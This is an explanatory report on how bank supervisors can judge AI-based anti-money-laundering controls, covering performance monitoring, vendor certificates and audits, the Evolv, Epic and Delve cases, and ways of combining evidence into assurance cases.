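An unchanged model can get worse because customers or criminals have changed, which researchers call drift. The bank can watch for some kinds of drift without knowing which payments are laundering, by tracking figures such as the average payment amount or the share of payments that go abroad. Those figures would reveal a broken data feed or a large new group of customers. But laundering makes up only 0.02% of the bank's payments, so the figures would hardly change even if every launderer switched to a new scheme overnight.

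To notice a fall in the detection rate, the bank needs to test the model regularly on cases with known answers and have a rule for deciding when a fall is real. Suppose it plants 100 such cases each quarter, and the model catches 80 in one quarter and 68 in the next. If the true detection rate had not changed, a difference at least that large would occur about 5% of the time. A bank that used this 5% standard every quarter would have only about a 37% chance of detecting a real fall from 80% to 70% in the first comparison after it happened. If it ran separate checks every month, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, it would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

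Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, argue that monitoring of medical AI is often manual, sporadic and reactive. They want methods that need few labelled cases and put explicit limits on false alarms and missed failures. A bank supervisor could similarly ask the bank to state in advance how large a fall in performance matters, how likely its monitoring is to detect such a fall within a given time, and what it will do if it detects one.

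Plans for monitoring AI in live use seem to be uncommon even in medicine. *The Open-Box Fallacy* cites a 2024 review of 692 AI devices approved by the FDA, which found that the documents for only 62, or 9.0%, contained a prospective study for monitoring the device once it was on the market. Some manufacturers may monitor their devices without mentioning it in these documents. A later count, *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, linked only 34 of the 1,357 devices to registered prospective trials. A trial is not routine monitoring, but the low numbers suggest that regulators and hospitals often have little systematic evidence of how a device performs in use.

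### Training on the control's own results

Monitoring data often become training data, and the control's mistakes can then reinforce themselves. Suppose the example bank retrains its model every year on its own records and labels every unflagged payment "harmless". The 40 laundering payments missed each month become 480 training examples a year with the wrong label. If they all belong to two schemes, the new model is trained to treat those schemes as normal and may give their payments even lower scores than before. Those payments would then be further below the alert threshold, so sampling just below it would find fewer of them.

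The bank can weaken this loop by adding cases it found without the model's help, such as those from random checks, the second detector and police requests. It could add seeds too, but could then no longer use those seeds to test the model. A supervisor should ask where the labels came from for each retraining, not only for the original model.

### Changes after sign-off

Sometimes the control itself changes. Erpenbach points out in *Board Oversight of AI* that a provider's routine update can change how a system behaves without prompting a new review, because the firm's paperwork still refers to the original approval. A new data source or a connection to another tool can have the same effect. Erpenbach recommends treating such changes as possible grounds for reopening the approval, not merely as maintenance.

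The example bank can detect silent updates with little effort by keeping 1,000 old payments and scoring them again every night. If the model hasn't changed, the scores will stay the same. A different score shows that something has changed, but not whether the change is an improvement, so the bank would follow it with a seeded test. If the model is a language model, its answers can vary by chance, so the bank would have to look for a shift in the share of alerts that the model closes.

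A system's role can also change while its software stays the same. Erpenbach gives the example of a tool that a firm introduces to support decisions but that ends up making them because people defer to it. Suppose the example bank's language model only recommends which alerts to close, and investigators overrule it 15% of the time in the first month but 1% of the time a year later. The model may have improved, or the investigators may have stopped checking. The bank could find out by planting some wrong recommendations and seeing whether investigators overrule them.

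### Reconstructing one decision

A supervisor can also use monitoring records to examine a single decision in detail. In a 2026 article in The Regulatory Review, *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills*, the technology manager Kostakis Bouzoukas proposed that firms do this regularly in "proof drills". A firm takes one recent case that an AI system influenced and has a limited time to assemble a file that an outsider can follow from beginning to end. Bouzoukas suggests 72 hours as a starting point for some kinds of work.

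The file has to contain four kinds of record. Suppose an examiner asks the example bank about an alert that the language model closed on 3 March.

| Record | What the bank would have to produce |
|---|---|
| What happened | The payment, its score, the closing note and any human edits, all with times |
| The system in force | The model versions, instructions and alert threshold on 3 March, and who approved them |
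| What the decision relied on | The account history and other information the model used, and where it came from |
| Responsibility and follow-up | The person responsible, the checks made, the monitoring figures for that period, and any later changes |

Bouzoukas would treat a failed drill as a sign of a weak control that the firm should fix and retest, not as proof of wrongdoing. That seems fair, since a bank can lose a log file by accident. But if the bank can't tell which version of the model closed an alert, it can't connect any test result to the decision to close it.

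A successful drill is good evidence that the bank kept adequate records of that case. It doesn't show that the decision was right, because a bank can document a mistake perfectly. It also shows little about other cases. If the bank could not reconstruct 10% of its decisions, it would still pass a drill on one random case 90% of the time, and it would pass drills on all ten of ten random cases 35% of the time. If the bank chose the cases itself, it would be even more likely to pass.

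The examiner should also pick payments from the bank's source systems and ask for the model's score for each one. Every case on the alert list reached the model, so an examiner who picks only from that list cannot find payments that never did. If 6% of payments never reached the model, as at Metro, 50 random picks from the source systems would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The same 50 picks would have only about one chance in 500 of including one of the 40 laundering payments that the model missed.

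## Vendor attestations and certificates

Many banks buy their payment model from a vendor, who may offer documents instead of the access the bank would need to test or inspect the model. These documents usually include attestations, which are signed statements by a vendor, firm or auditor that a control meets stated criteria. An attestation can be accurate without covering the detection rate, so a supervisor has to find out what the signatory examined.

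### What each document covers

The table lists documents that a supervisor is likely to meet. The bank itself produces the last one.

| Document | Who signs | Who pays | What they examined | Was detection measured? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's own claim | Often nobody | Vendor | Whatever the vendor chose | Sometimes, by the vendor |
| Model or system card | The developer, often with no named person | Developer | The developer's own tests | Often, on cases the developer chose |
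| SOC 2 report, type 1 | An accounting firm | Vendor | Design of the vendor's controls on one date | No |
| SOC 2 report, type 2 | An accounting firm | Vendor | Design and operation over a period, often 3 to 12 months | No |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | A certification body | Vendor | How the vendor manages its AI work | No |
| EU declaration of conformity | The provider, after an outside check in some cases | Provider | The system and its paperwork, against the AI Act | Yes, but with no general minimum |
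| New York Part 504 certification | The bank's board or a senior officer | Bank | The bank's own monitoring programme | The rule requires testing, but no detection rate |

A model card describes a model's purpose, tests and known limits, and a system card does the same for a whole product. A good card names the version and the test data, which gives outsiders something to criticise. But the developer chose the tests, ran them and wrote up the results.

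SOC 2 reports follow rules from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). They can cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy, but only security is compulsory. If a vendor sells a model that screens payments for money laundering, an auditor might check that only authorised engineers can change the software. A type 1 report covers whether such controls are designed effectively and a type 2 report also covers whether they operate effectively, but neither covers how much laundering the model catches.

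When a SOC 2 report covers "processing integrity", the auditor judges the system against the vendor's own commitments. If the vendor promised only to return a score for every payment within two seconds, a model that gave every payment a score of 5 could pass. A SOC 2 report also usually lists controls that the customer has to operate, such as sending complete data. Metro Bank's monitoring system could therefore have come from a vendor with a clean report, and the missing records would still have been Metro's responsibility.

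ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. A certificate normally lasts three years, with yearly checks. *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (Cilla Ugarte, Patricio Guisado and colleagues, 2026) calls it the strongest sign of due diligence now available, but notes that it covers organisational governance, not the technical evidence the EU's AI Act requires.

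They propose software that produces such evidence automatically during model training. Their credit-scoring example shows that technical evidence can also be weak. The model scored 79.5% on a check that required 70% accuracy. But 700 of the 1,000 applicants in the data were good risks, so approving everybody would have been 70% accurate. A signed record that the model passed would be true, but meeting that threshold is almost no evidence that the model works.

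Under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must carry out a conformity assessment before selling it. For most uses on the Act's high-risk list, the provider does this assessment itself. An outside body takes part for some biometric systems and for products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for systems on the list and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The provider must state the system's accuracy, but the Act sets no general minimum. A model that monitors payments for money laundering is probably not on the list.

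New York's Part 504 requires the board or a senior officer of a state-regulated bank to certify to the state's financial regulator, by 15 April each year, that the bank's transaction monitoring and sanctions filtering comply with the rule. The rule requires end-to-end testing. It also requires checks that data arrives complete and accurate, which Metro lacked. In 2022 the regulator fined Robinhood's cryptocurrency business $30 million, partly because the firm had certified compliance for 2019 when its programme fell short. Certification gives named people a strong reason to ask questions before they sign, but it adds little if they ask only the head of compliance.

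### Vendors' claims and results in use

Evolv Technologies sells walk-through scanners that it advertised as using AI to tell weapons from harmless objects. In November 2024, when more than 800 schools in 40 states had them, the US Federal Trade Commission brought a complaint alleging that Evolv had deceptively claimed the scanners would detect all weapons and ignore harmless personal items. In October 2022, a scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife, which somebody then used to stab a student. The school raised the sensitivity, and the false-alarm rate rose to 50%. The superintendent of schools in Utica, New York, where a stabbing took place, told the BBC that the system "truly, truly does not find knives".

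The complaint also concerned the claim that the scanner was convenient. According to Ferguson (2024), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, the complaint alleged that the scanner did not reliably detect guns and knives at average settings, and that at settings that could detect them, false alarms removed much of its advantage over metal detectors. The buyer therefore needs the detection rate and the false alarm rate for the same setting.

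Evolv also advertised a report by a university-based centre for safety at sports venues as validation by a "fully independent third party". According to Ferguson's description of the complaint, Evolv had helped the centre design the experiment, worked with it to remove negative findings from the report, and sponsored lunches at its conferences. The BBC also reported that Evolv had falsely claimed that the British government had tested and approved its technology. A supervisor who asked only whether an outside body had tested the product would have been reassured by these claims.

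Evolv disagreed with the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv announces resolution of FTC inquiry* (2024). The company also stressed that the FTC had not challenged the fundamental effectiveness of its technology. The case did concern Evolv's claims, and the settlement does not establish how many weapons the scanners catch.

The court order attached to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) sets a standard that supervisors could borrow. Evolv may make claims about detection, false alarms or test results only if it already has competent and reliable evidence for them. Qualified people must have produced that evidence objectively, using methods their profession accepts. The evidence must also be sufficient in light of all the relevant and reliable evidence, so a company with one favorable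 test and five unfavorable ones can't rely on the favorable one alone.

The order let some schools cancel their contracts, but not those that had first run a pilot of at least 30 days. Presumably a school that had tried the scanner for a month had less reason to say the advertising had misled it.

A vendor's figure can also mislead even when nobody has hidden anything. Epic Systems, whose records software many American hospitals use, supplies a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic had reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83, where guessing would score 0.5. In a 2021 paper, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital and found an AUROC of 0.63. At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged only 33% of the 2,552 stays with sepsis. It raised alerts on 18% of all stays,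 and 12% of those stays involved sepsis.

Timing may explain much of the gap. Wong and colleagues counted only the scores that the model gave before sepsis began. When they also counted scores from the next three hours, the AUROC rose to 0.80, within Epic's range. By then doctors may already have ordered tests and antibiotics, and those orders are strong evidence of sepsis that the model can use. A payment model would have a similar advantage if its vendor counted accounts that it flagged only after the police had asked about them. The vendor could then report an excellent score for flagging accounts that the bank already had reason to suspect.

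Epic replied that a hospital needs to tune the model before using it, and that the researchers had not done so. That may be a fair criticism of the test, but it is also a reason not to rely on the vendor's figure, because an untuned model may perform quite differently at a new hospital. Either way, the hospital has to run its own test. Wong and colleagues could run one because their hospital was a customer and held both the scores and the patients' records.

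### The allegations against Delve

An auditor's signature makes a vendor's claim more credible only if the auditor did the work. Delve, a start-up, sells software to help companies get SOC 2 reports and similar documents. In March 2026 DeepDelver, an anonymous author who claimed to work for one of Delve's clients, accused the company of faking compliance. DeepDelver (2026), in *Delve*, analysed leaked files that included 494 SOC 2 reports, many of them drafts. All but one contained the same sentence about security software on employees' devices.

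Overlap between clients' reports proves little by itself. Delve replied in its *Response to Misleading Claims* that its clients adopt a fixed set of controls based on accepted standards, so their reports naturally overlap. It also denied issuing reports, saying that independent licensed auditors test the controls and write the final opinions. It said the ready-made policies and board minutes in its software are only templates for clients to edit.

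Shared standards can more easily explain why hundreds of companies have the same controls than why they all reported the same outcomes over three months. According to DeepDelver, all 259 type 2 reports in the leak recorded no security incidents, no significant changes to key staff roles and no departing customers. The sentence about security incidents was missing the same word in every report. If each company independently had a 95% chance of keeping all its customers during the period, the chance that all 259 did so would be 0.95²⁵⁹, or less than one in 500,000.

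DeepDelver also found draft reports that contained the auditor's conclusions before the client had described its own systems. Delve responds that auditors do their testing after the draft is written. DeepDelver replies that, in the cases compared, the final report matched the draft except for a digital signature. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) notes that, if the allegations are accurate, hundreds of companies may be relying on attestations that don't reflect real testing.

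Delve's chief executive, Karun Kaushik, later conceded in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks* that the company "moved quickly to scale" and "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". He announced that Delve was removing some audit firms from its network, offering free new audits and stopping any automation that touched the auditors' work. But he also blamed the affair on a cyberattack and a smear campaign that used fabricated claims and data taken out of context. The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) reports that Y Combinator, the start-up programme that had backed Delve, quietly dropped the company from its directory.

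The allegations remain disputed, but a supervisor can learn from them without settling them. A single Delve-style SOC 2 report would have looked normal, and the pattern appeared only when somebody compared hundreds. Supervisors are well placed to do this because they see documents from many firms. If two unrelated vendors have reports from the same auditor with identical test results, the supervisor can ask for the auditor's working papers, which should include dated samples and the name of whoever checked them.

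The supervisor also needs to check the stated scope against the tests. DeepDelver describes one report that listed all five SOC 2 categories in its scope but contained tests only for security. Anyone could have found this by reading past the opinion at the front, but only if the vendor had provided the full report rather than just a website badge.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

In most of these arrangements, the company that wants a good report chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor who finds too many problems may lose the client to one who finds fewer. A field experiment in India measured the effect of this conflict of interest.

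In the state of Gujarat, many industrial plants had to pay private firms for yearly pollution audits. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state regulator on a two-year study of 473 plants, published in 2013. Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air. Independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the legal limit.

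The researchers changed the rules for about half of the plants, chosen at random. They randomly assigned an auditor to each of these plants and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers repeated the measurements at some plants, and in the second year the auditors' pay also depended on accuracy. Auditors under these rules were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants then cut their pollution, presumably because they expected the regulator to see true readings.

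Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time. They reported more honestly at the plants with the new rules but kept understating pollution at the others. A regulator therefore could not have solved the problem just by striking off a few bad firms.

All three measures could work for AI controls. A supervisor or an industry body could keep a list of qualified testers and draw one for each vendor. Vendors would pay a fixed fee into a common fund. A second tester would repeat a random sample of the tests. If a fifth of a testing firm's reports were unsound, a random check of 14 would have about a 96% chance of including at least one unsound report.

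The fixed fee may matter as much as the random draw, because careful work costs money. DeepDelver says that Delve cut its price for a SOC 2 package from $15,000 to $6,000 during negotiations and included a second certificate and a 200-hour security test. Even if the whole $6,000 had gone to the security test, it would have paid only $30 an hour. A supervisor can ask what an attestation cost and how many hours it took.

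A back-check is easier at a factory than on a payment model. Two engineers who measure the same chimney should get about the same reading, and both readings can be compared with a legal limit. Two testers who run a payment model on the same 300 cases should also agree, but if the labels are wrong, they will agree on the wrong detection rate. Back-checks would therefore expose invented results much more reliably than they would expose badly designed tests. Random assignment also requires enough competent testers to draw from, and few people know both money laundering and machine learning well. And because the experiment introduced its measures as a package, it doesn't show how well any one of them would work alone.

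### The case for relying on certificates

Four American trade groups argue in the Consumer Bankers Association's *Third Party Risk Management* (2026) that if every customer tested every vendor, much of the work would be needless repetition. A bank may have hundreds or thousands of vendors, and different banks send the same vendors similar questions. The groups want a shared set of questions that regulators would accept as meeting the basic requirements, and they want regulators to support certification schemes. One of the groups represents financial technology companies, which would have fewer questionnaires to answer.

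Vendors also have good reason to keep some information secret. If the vendor of a payment model showed its detection logic to 500 banks, the logic would probably leak, and launderers could study it. Letting one auditor examine it under a duty of confidentiality is much less risky.

For small banks, a shared test may be the only way to get a good estimate. Suppose a small bank handles 10,000 payments a month, of which two are laundering, the same proportion as at the example bank. The bank would need twelve and a half years to receive 300 of those. A certification body that pooled confirmed cases from many banks could assemble 300 in weeks and keep them secret from vendors. If it published the results, every small bank would have a better estimate of how the model handles known types of laundering than it could produce alone.

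The Federal Reserve and its fellow agencies are less accommodating in SR 26-2. They accept that vendors may withhold code, data or methods, but hold that the principles of model validation still apply. The bank or an outside party should validate the product, and the bank should understand its design, development data and performance. The bank should also keep checking that the model is accurate and still suits its purpose, and should document and justify any customisation. The agencies do not treat a certificate as a substitute for any of this. However, their guidance isn't binding and excludes generative AI.

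The trade groups reply that a bank often can't get the information it requests from vendors. Dominant vendors, particularly in cloud computing and AI, may refuse to share test results or grant audit rights, and the bank may have no alternative vendor. The groups argue that examiners should not criticise a bank for failing to obtain information that isn't commercially available. That is reasonable as a rule about blame, but the information is still necessary. A supervisor can excuse the bank for not having a detection rate and still decline to accept that the control works.

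The groups' own report also describes one-off validation as increasingly inadequate because vendors update AI models continuously, and it recommends continuous monitoring and "circuit breakers" that contain a failure. Certificates can become outdated in the same way, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on them.

Dividing the work by subject makes the two positions easier to reconcile. A vendor protects its servers and approves software changes the same way for every customer, so one good auditor can examine both for all of them. The completeness of the data feed, the alert threshold and the investigators' workload differ from bank to bank. A shared test can measure detection of common types of laundering, but the figure may not hold for a particular customer, as Epic's model shows. The small bank should therefore accept the shared figure as a starting point and plant some test payments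 of its own, which it can send through its own app without the vendor's permission.

### Contract terms that make an attestation checkable

A bank has the most bargaining power over a vendor before it signs the contract. Four kinds of contract term would let the bank or its supervisor check the vendor's attestations later.

The bank, or an outside tester acting for it, should be able to run its own test cases on the exact version the bank uses, as often as reasonably needed. These should include secret tests in live operation. Some software licences forbid customers to publish performance tests, so the contract should expressly allow the bank to show results to its supervisor, and preferably to other customers.

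*Change notices.* The vendor should announce any change to the model, its training data or its default settings, say 30 days ahead, and keep the old version running until the bank has compared the two. An urgent fix for a new laundering scheme can't wait 30 days, so the vendor could install it at once and report it within a day. The vendor should also state in each notice whether each existing certificate still covers the new version. The bank can check for unannounced changes by scoring the same old payments every night and comparing the results.

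The vendor should supply the raw results for each test case, with customers' names removed. These should include the score, the label, the label's source, the date and the model version. The bank can then apply its own alert threshold to the scores and calculate the detection rate. The vendor should also list every test it ran on that version, including abandoned ones, and provide the full text of any outside report, including earlier drafts. If their contracts had required this, Evolv's customers could have asked for the negative findings that, according to the complaint, the company had helped to remove.

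A vendor's promise to "detect money laundering" is unenforceable in practice because nobody knows how much the model misses. A better promise refers to something both sides can count. Suppose the vendor charges $75,000 a quarter and agrees to refund it if the model flags fewer than 70 of 100 planted payments designed by an outside party. If the model's true detection rate on such payments is 80%, the vendor will owe the refund in fewer than one quarter in 100. If the true rate is 60%, it will owe the refund in about 39 quarters out of 40. A vendor that knows its model is weak would be foolish to sign, so willingness to sign is some evidence that the model works.

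A refund would fall far short of a fine like Metro's £16.7 million, and the bank remains accountable to its supervisor regardless of what the vendor promised. The contract should therefore also let the bank leave without penalty if the model fails an agreed test or the vendor loses a certificate, and require the vendor to keep the service running while the bank installs a replacement.

Large vendors may refuse all of this, especially to a small bank. The trade groups report that banks negotiate more successfully when they can point to detailed regulatory guidance, and some fear that vaguer guidance would weaken banks' bargaining position. They suggest that banks report refusals to the regulators, who could then see which vendors refuse most often and examine some of them directly under the Bank Service Company Act, which covers companies that serve banks. Until that happens, a supervisor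 can limit how far a bank relies on a model it isn't allowed to test, for example by requiring the bank to keep running its old rules alongside the model.

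## Combining evidence into a case for sign-off

A supervisor usually has to judge several pieces of evidence together. The example bank might present a vendor's certificate, a seeded test, a red-team report and a year of monitoring records for the same payment model.

### How far one result should move a supervisor

Bayes' theorem shows how far a result should move a supervisor, given how likely that result would be from a sound control and from a failing one:

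odds after the result = odds before × P(result | sound) / P(result | failing)

The likelihood ratio is the share of sound controls that would produce a piece of evidence divided by the share of failing controls that would. Suppose a supervisor starts with even odds that a control is sound. If 95% of sound controls get a certificate but so do 80% of failing ones, the ratio is only about 1.19, and a certificate raises the chance that the control is sound from 50% to 54%. If the control also passes a seeded test that 90% of sound controls and 10% of failing ones would pass, the ratio for that test is 9, and the chance rises to 91%.

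These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. A supervisor could start by counting how many of the controls it later found to be failing had a certificate. On the same figures, a missing certificate would be more informative than a certificate. Only 5% of sound controls lack one, compared with 20% of failing ones, so its absence would lower the chance that a control is sound from 50% to 20%.

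Confidence in a system can be high after a weak test if it was already high before the test. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) gives an example with invented inputs, in which correct software passes its tests 98.5% of the time and faulty software passes 33% of the time. Correct software is only about three times as likely to pass as faulty software, yet the calculation gives 99.5% confidence that software which passes is correct, because the inputs imply 98.5% confidence before the tests. If a bank reports 99.5% confidence in a model, the supervisor should ask what the figure was before the bank tested it.

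### When a second result adds little

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if a failing control that has passed one test is no more likely than other failing controls to pass the next. If the bank sent the same 100 seeded payments through the same model again, it would get the same result whether or not the model was sound. The second test's ratio would therefore be 1, and the chance would stay at 91%. A supervisor who multiplied by 9 again would wrongly arrive at 99%. New seeded payments from the same designer would give a ratio between 1 and 9, because the designer may not know about the schemes that the model misses.

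Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, studied a system that must fail less than once in 1,000 demands. The evidence is a long run of tests without a failure and a mathematical proof that the software meets its specification. The tests can mislead if the oracle, the method for judging whether each output is right, is wrong, and the proof can mislead if the specification is wrong. With one set of beliefs, an expert has 12% doubt about the claim after either the tests or the proof alone, and 4.5% after both. Multiplying the two doubts, which would be right only if they were independent, would have given 1.4%.

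The two lines of evidence provide much less assurance together if both can fail for the same reason. In another example, the expert thinks there is a 20% chance that the specification is wrong. After a successful proof and 4,602 tests without a failure, the remaining doubt is about 0.02% if the oracle would still be right when the specification is wrong, but 9.8% if the oracle would be wrong too. The example bank has this problem if the labels for both its training data and its test come from the old rules.

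Favourable evidence can even reduce confidence. Littlewood and Wright found that, under one set of prior beliefs, passing 17,921 tests without a failure lowers confidence from 99.6% to 66.8%, because the perfect run makes it more likely that the oracle, which judges whether each test passed, is broken. Under another set, adding a successful proof to successful tests lowers confidence from 99.96% to 96.7%, although the proof alone would have raised it. They searched for these cases deliberately, acknowledge that some of the beliefs look unrealistic, and leave open whether real experts would run into the problem. Still, the cases give a supervisor another reason to distrust a perfect score until someone has checked the labels.

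### The assurance case

The ratio also depends on the claim, so a supervisor needs to keep the claims apart and see which evidence supports each one.

An assurance case combines evidence into a written argument that supports a claim about a system step by step and records the doubts that remain. The idea comes from safety engineering, where engineers call it a safety case. Kelly (2003) describes how European regulators moved away from mostly requiring compliance with detailed codes and shifted responsibility back to developers and operators, who had to argue that their systems were acceptably safe. Railway and car standards require such cases, and some AI developers have begun to write them.

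Bloomfield and Rushby have developed a stricter version called Assurance 2.0, which separates what someone measured from what the measurement means. For example, a bank might measure that the model flagged 80 of 100 seeded payments, but the claim it needs is that the model catches about 80% of known types of laundering. That claim follows from the measurement only if the seeded payments resemble real laundering. Assurance 2.0 requires the bank to write down such conditions, because they are often the main source of remaining doubt.

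Suppose the example bank wants to show that it will act on at least half of the laundering in its payments over the next year. Its case needs a branch for each of the seven claims contained in "works as intended". The last column gives an assessor's confidence, invented for this example, that each claim holds well enough.

| Claim | Main evidence | Recorded doubt | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The purpose is right | A list of all payment types, compared with what the model screens | Staff may have left a new product off the list | 95% |
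| All inputs arrive | A daily match of every payment by reference number | The match leaves out payments that staff corrected by hand | 95% |
| The model detects true cases | It flagged 80 of 100 seeded payments | The seeds may be easier than real laundering | 90% |
| It works for this bank's customers | Seeds imitated both salaried customers and small exporters | Only 20 seeds imitated exporters | 85% |
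| **It works against opponents (weakest branch)** | The vendor's red-team report, 14 months old | Nobody has attacked the current version | 30% |
| It keeps working | New seeds every quarter | A modest fall could go unnoticed for several quarters | 90% |
| Someone acts on the alerts | Investigators escalated 60 of the 80 flagged seeds | They may have recognised some seeds | 85% |

Without the table, the supervisor would have had to notice that none of the bank's documents covered attacks on the current version.

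### Paper safety

On 2 September 2006 a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft type had a safety case. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's extract from *The Nimrod Review*, BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team wrote it, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books.

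The review, by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the safety case had missed the main dangers. Most people involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the case as paperwork. *Zen and Safety Cases* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) later listed further faults in the military's safety cases, including excessive length, obscure language and audits that checked only the process. A bank that has already paid for a model has a similar reason to assume it works and to look for documents that confirm it.

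Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has criticized safety cases more broadly. One of her objections, according to *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025), is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a conclusion already reached. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* quotes her statement that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had "much higher accident rates". That comparison is weak evidence, because drilling at sea is dangerous with or without a safety case. The objection about bias is stronger. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports research suggesting that it is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to produce a safety case free of such bias.

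The Nimrod review concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risks and prevented the loss (quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*), so its findings are not a reason to reject safety cases altogether. Haddon-Cave wanted to rename them "Risk Cases" so that the people writing them would start by looking for dangers. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins also take confirmation bias seriously, but they reject some other objections, which they say rest on false premises, such as the belief that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development.

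Assurance 2.0 tries to counter the bias by requiring a search for defeaters, or reasons the argument might be wrong. The team making the case must refute each defeater, fix the problem, or show that the remaining risk is negligible. It must also count small doubts of the same kind, because ten might be acceptable when a hundred would not be. In the bank's case, the defeater "nobody has attacked the current version" is too serious to record and then ignore.

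However, people who want a sign-off may search for defeaters half-heartedly. A supervisor could ask outsiders to search instead, and test them by planting a few errors in the case beforehand. If the outsiders find only one of five planted errors, they have probably missed some real ones too.

### Invented precision

Another objection to the confidence figures in the bank's table is that nobody knows how to check them. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway found little evidence that any of the techniques they examined would give trustworthy results in practice. Bloomfield and Rushby report that Graydon and Holloway altered examples published by the techniques' inventors. In one example, cutting confidence in the completeness of a hazard list from 99.9% to 0.01% lowered the calculated confidence in the system's safety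 only from 90.0% to 86.4%.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that words can mislead as well. Officials understood "fair chance" in different ways before the failed US-backed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. But they also cite the Challenger space shuttle disaster, before which managers relied on numerical risk estimates despite engineers' serious concerns. In Assurance 2.0, assessors therefore calculate confidence only after they have checked the logic and dealt with the defeaters, so an argument with a 0.01% branch would be rejected before that step. This is a good defence of using numbers to compare branches or decide where to look next, but it does not show that a figure such as 85% is right.

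### Averages and minimums

The bank needs all seven claims to hold, so confidence in the whole case can't be higher than confidence in the least likely claim, which is 30%. If the claims were independent, confidence in the whole case would be the product of the seven figures, about 16%. The average confidence across the claims, 81%, is therefore a misleading summary of the case.

Averaging is appropriate when the branches divide the cases between them. If one branch covered domestic payments and another covered foreign ones, the bank could weight its confidence in each by its share of the risk. Averaging would be wrong for claims that all have to be true, and it would also let the bank raise its score by splitting up its strong branches. With one branch at 95% and another at 50%, the average is 72.5%. If the bank split the first into ten smaller branches at 95% each, the average would rise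 to 90.9%.

*The Open-Box Fallacy*, the position paper that argues for approving uses of AI rather than models, proposes a minimum rule instead. Its measure, Verification Coverage, scores a use of AI 1 or 0 on each of six things: a defined scope, a way to check outputs, monitoring, a named responsible party, a route for affected people to appeal, and agreed triggers for withdrawal. The lowest score determines the result. If the example bank had everything except withdrawal triggers, its average would be 83%, but its lowest score would be 0, so its use would not be approved until the triggers were agreed.

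A score of 1 shows only that something is present and documented. A model that caught 5% of laundering could score 1 on all six, which is why the paper treats a full score as permission to consider a use, not as a reason to approve it. A minimum rule can also be too strict when applied to confidence in every claim. No firm can be very confident that a control will resist every opponent, so the supervisor might reject every control. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) makes the related point that high overall confidence is very hard to reach when every claim in an argument has to hold. Even if a new red-team test raised the bank's weakest branch to 85%, the product would be only 45%.

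### Four findings instead of a score

*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) also rejects averaging, because strength in one area can hide a serious weakness in another. It proposes a "Validity Case", in which an institution states each claim it relies on and the evidence for it. An assessor then reaches one of four findings, each with its own response. The Validity Case was written for decisions about people, such as hiring, but it transfers easily to a payment model.

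| Finding | Response | What it might mean at the example bank |
|---|---|---|
| The claim has no defensible meaning | Reword or withdraw it | The bank stops saying that the model "identifies criminals", since it only scores payments |
| The claim is clear but the evidence is too weak | Get more evidence, narrow the use, or hold off | The bank orders a red-team test of the current version |
| The evidence supports a limited use | Allow only that use | The model screens salaried customers' payments but not exporters' |
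| The evidence contradicts the claim | Suspend the use and review past decisions | Payments from new accounts turn out to be missing, so the bank screens them again |

Mukundan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that the Validity Case works, and that a completed template provides no assurance by itself. The main advantage of the Validity Case over a score is that the supervisor learns what to do next.

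### Decisions between yes and no

Conditions can reduce the harm from a mistaken approval, so they affect how much evidence a supervisor needs. Bloomfield and Rushby give a simple formula for overall risk:

*R* = *P* × *R*(case right) + (1 − *P*) × *R*(case wrong)

Here *P* is confidence in the case. Suppose the bank's new model misses 40 of 200 laundering payments a month if it is sound and all 200 if it is failing, while the old rules miss 110. The table compares four decisions using the chances calculated earlier, which were 54% with only a certificate and 91% with both a certificate and a seeded test.

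| Decision | Missed a month if sound | Missed a month if failing | Expected misses at 54% | Expected misses at 91% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the old rules | 110 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| Replace them for a year | 40 | 200 | 113 | 54 |
| Replace them, but restore them after three months if the model is failing | 40 | 133 | 82 | 48 |
| Run both | 30 | 110 | 67 | 37 |

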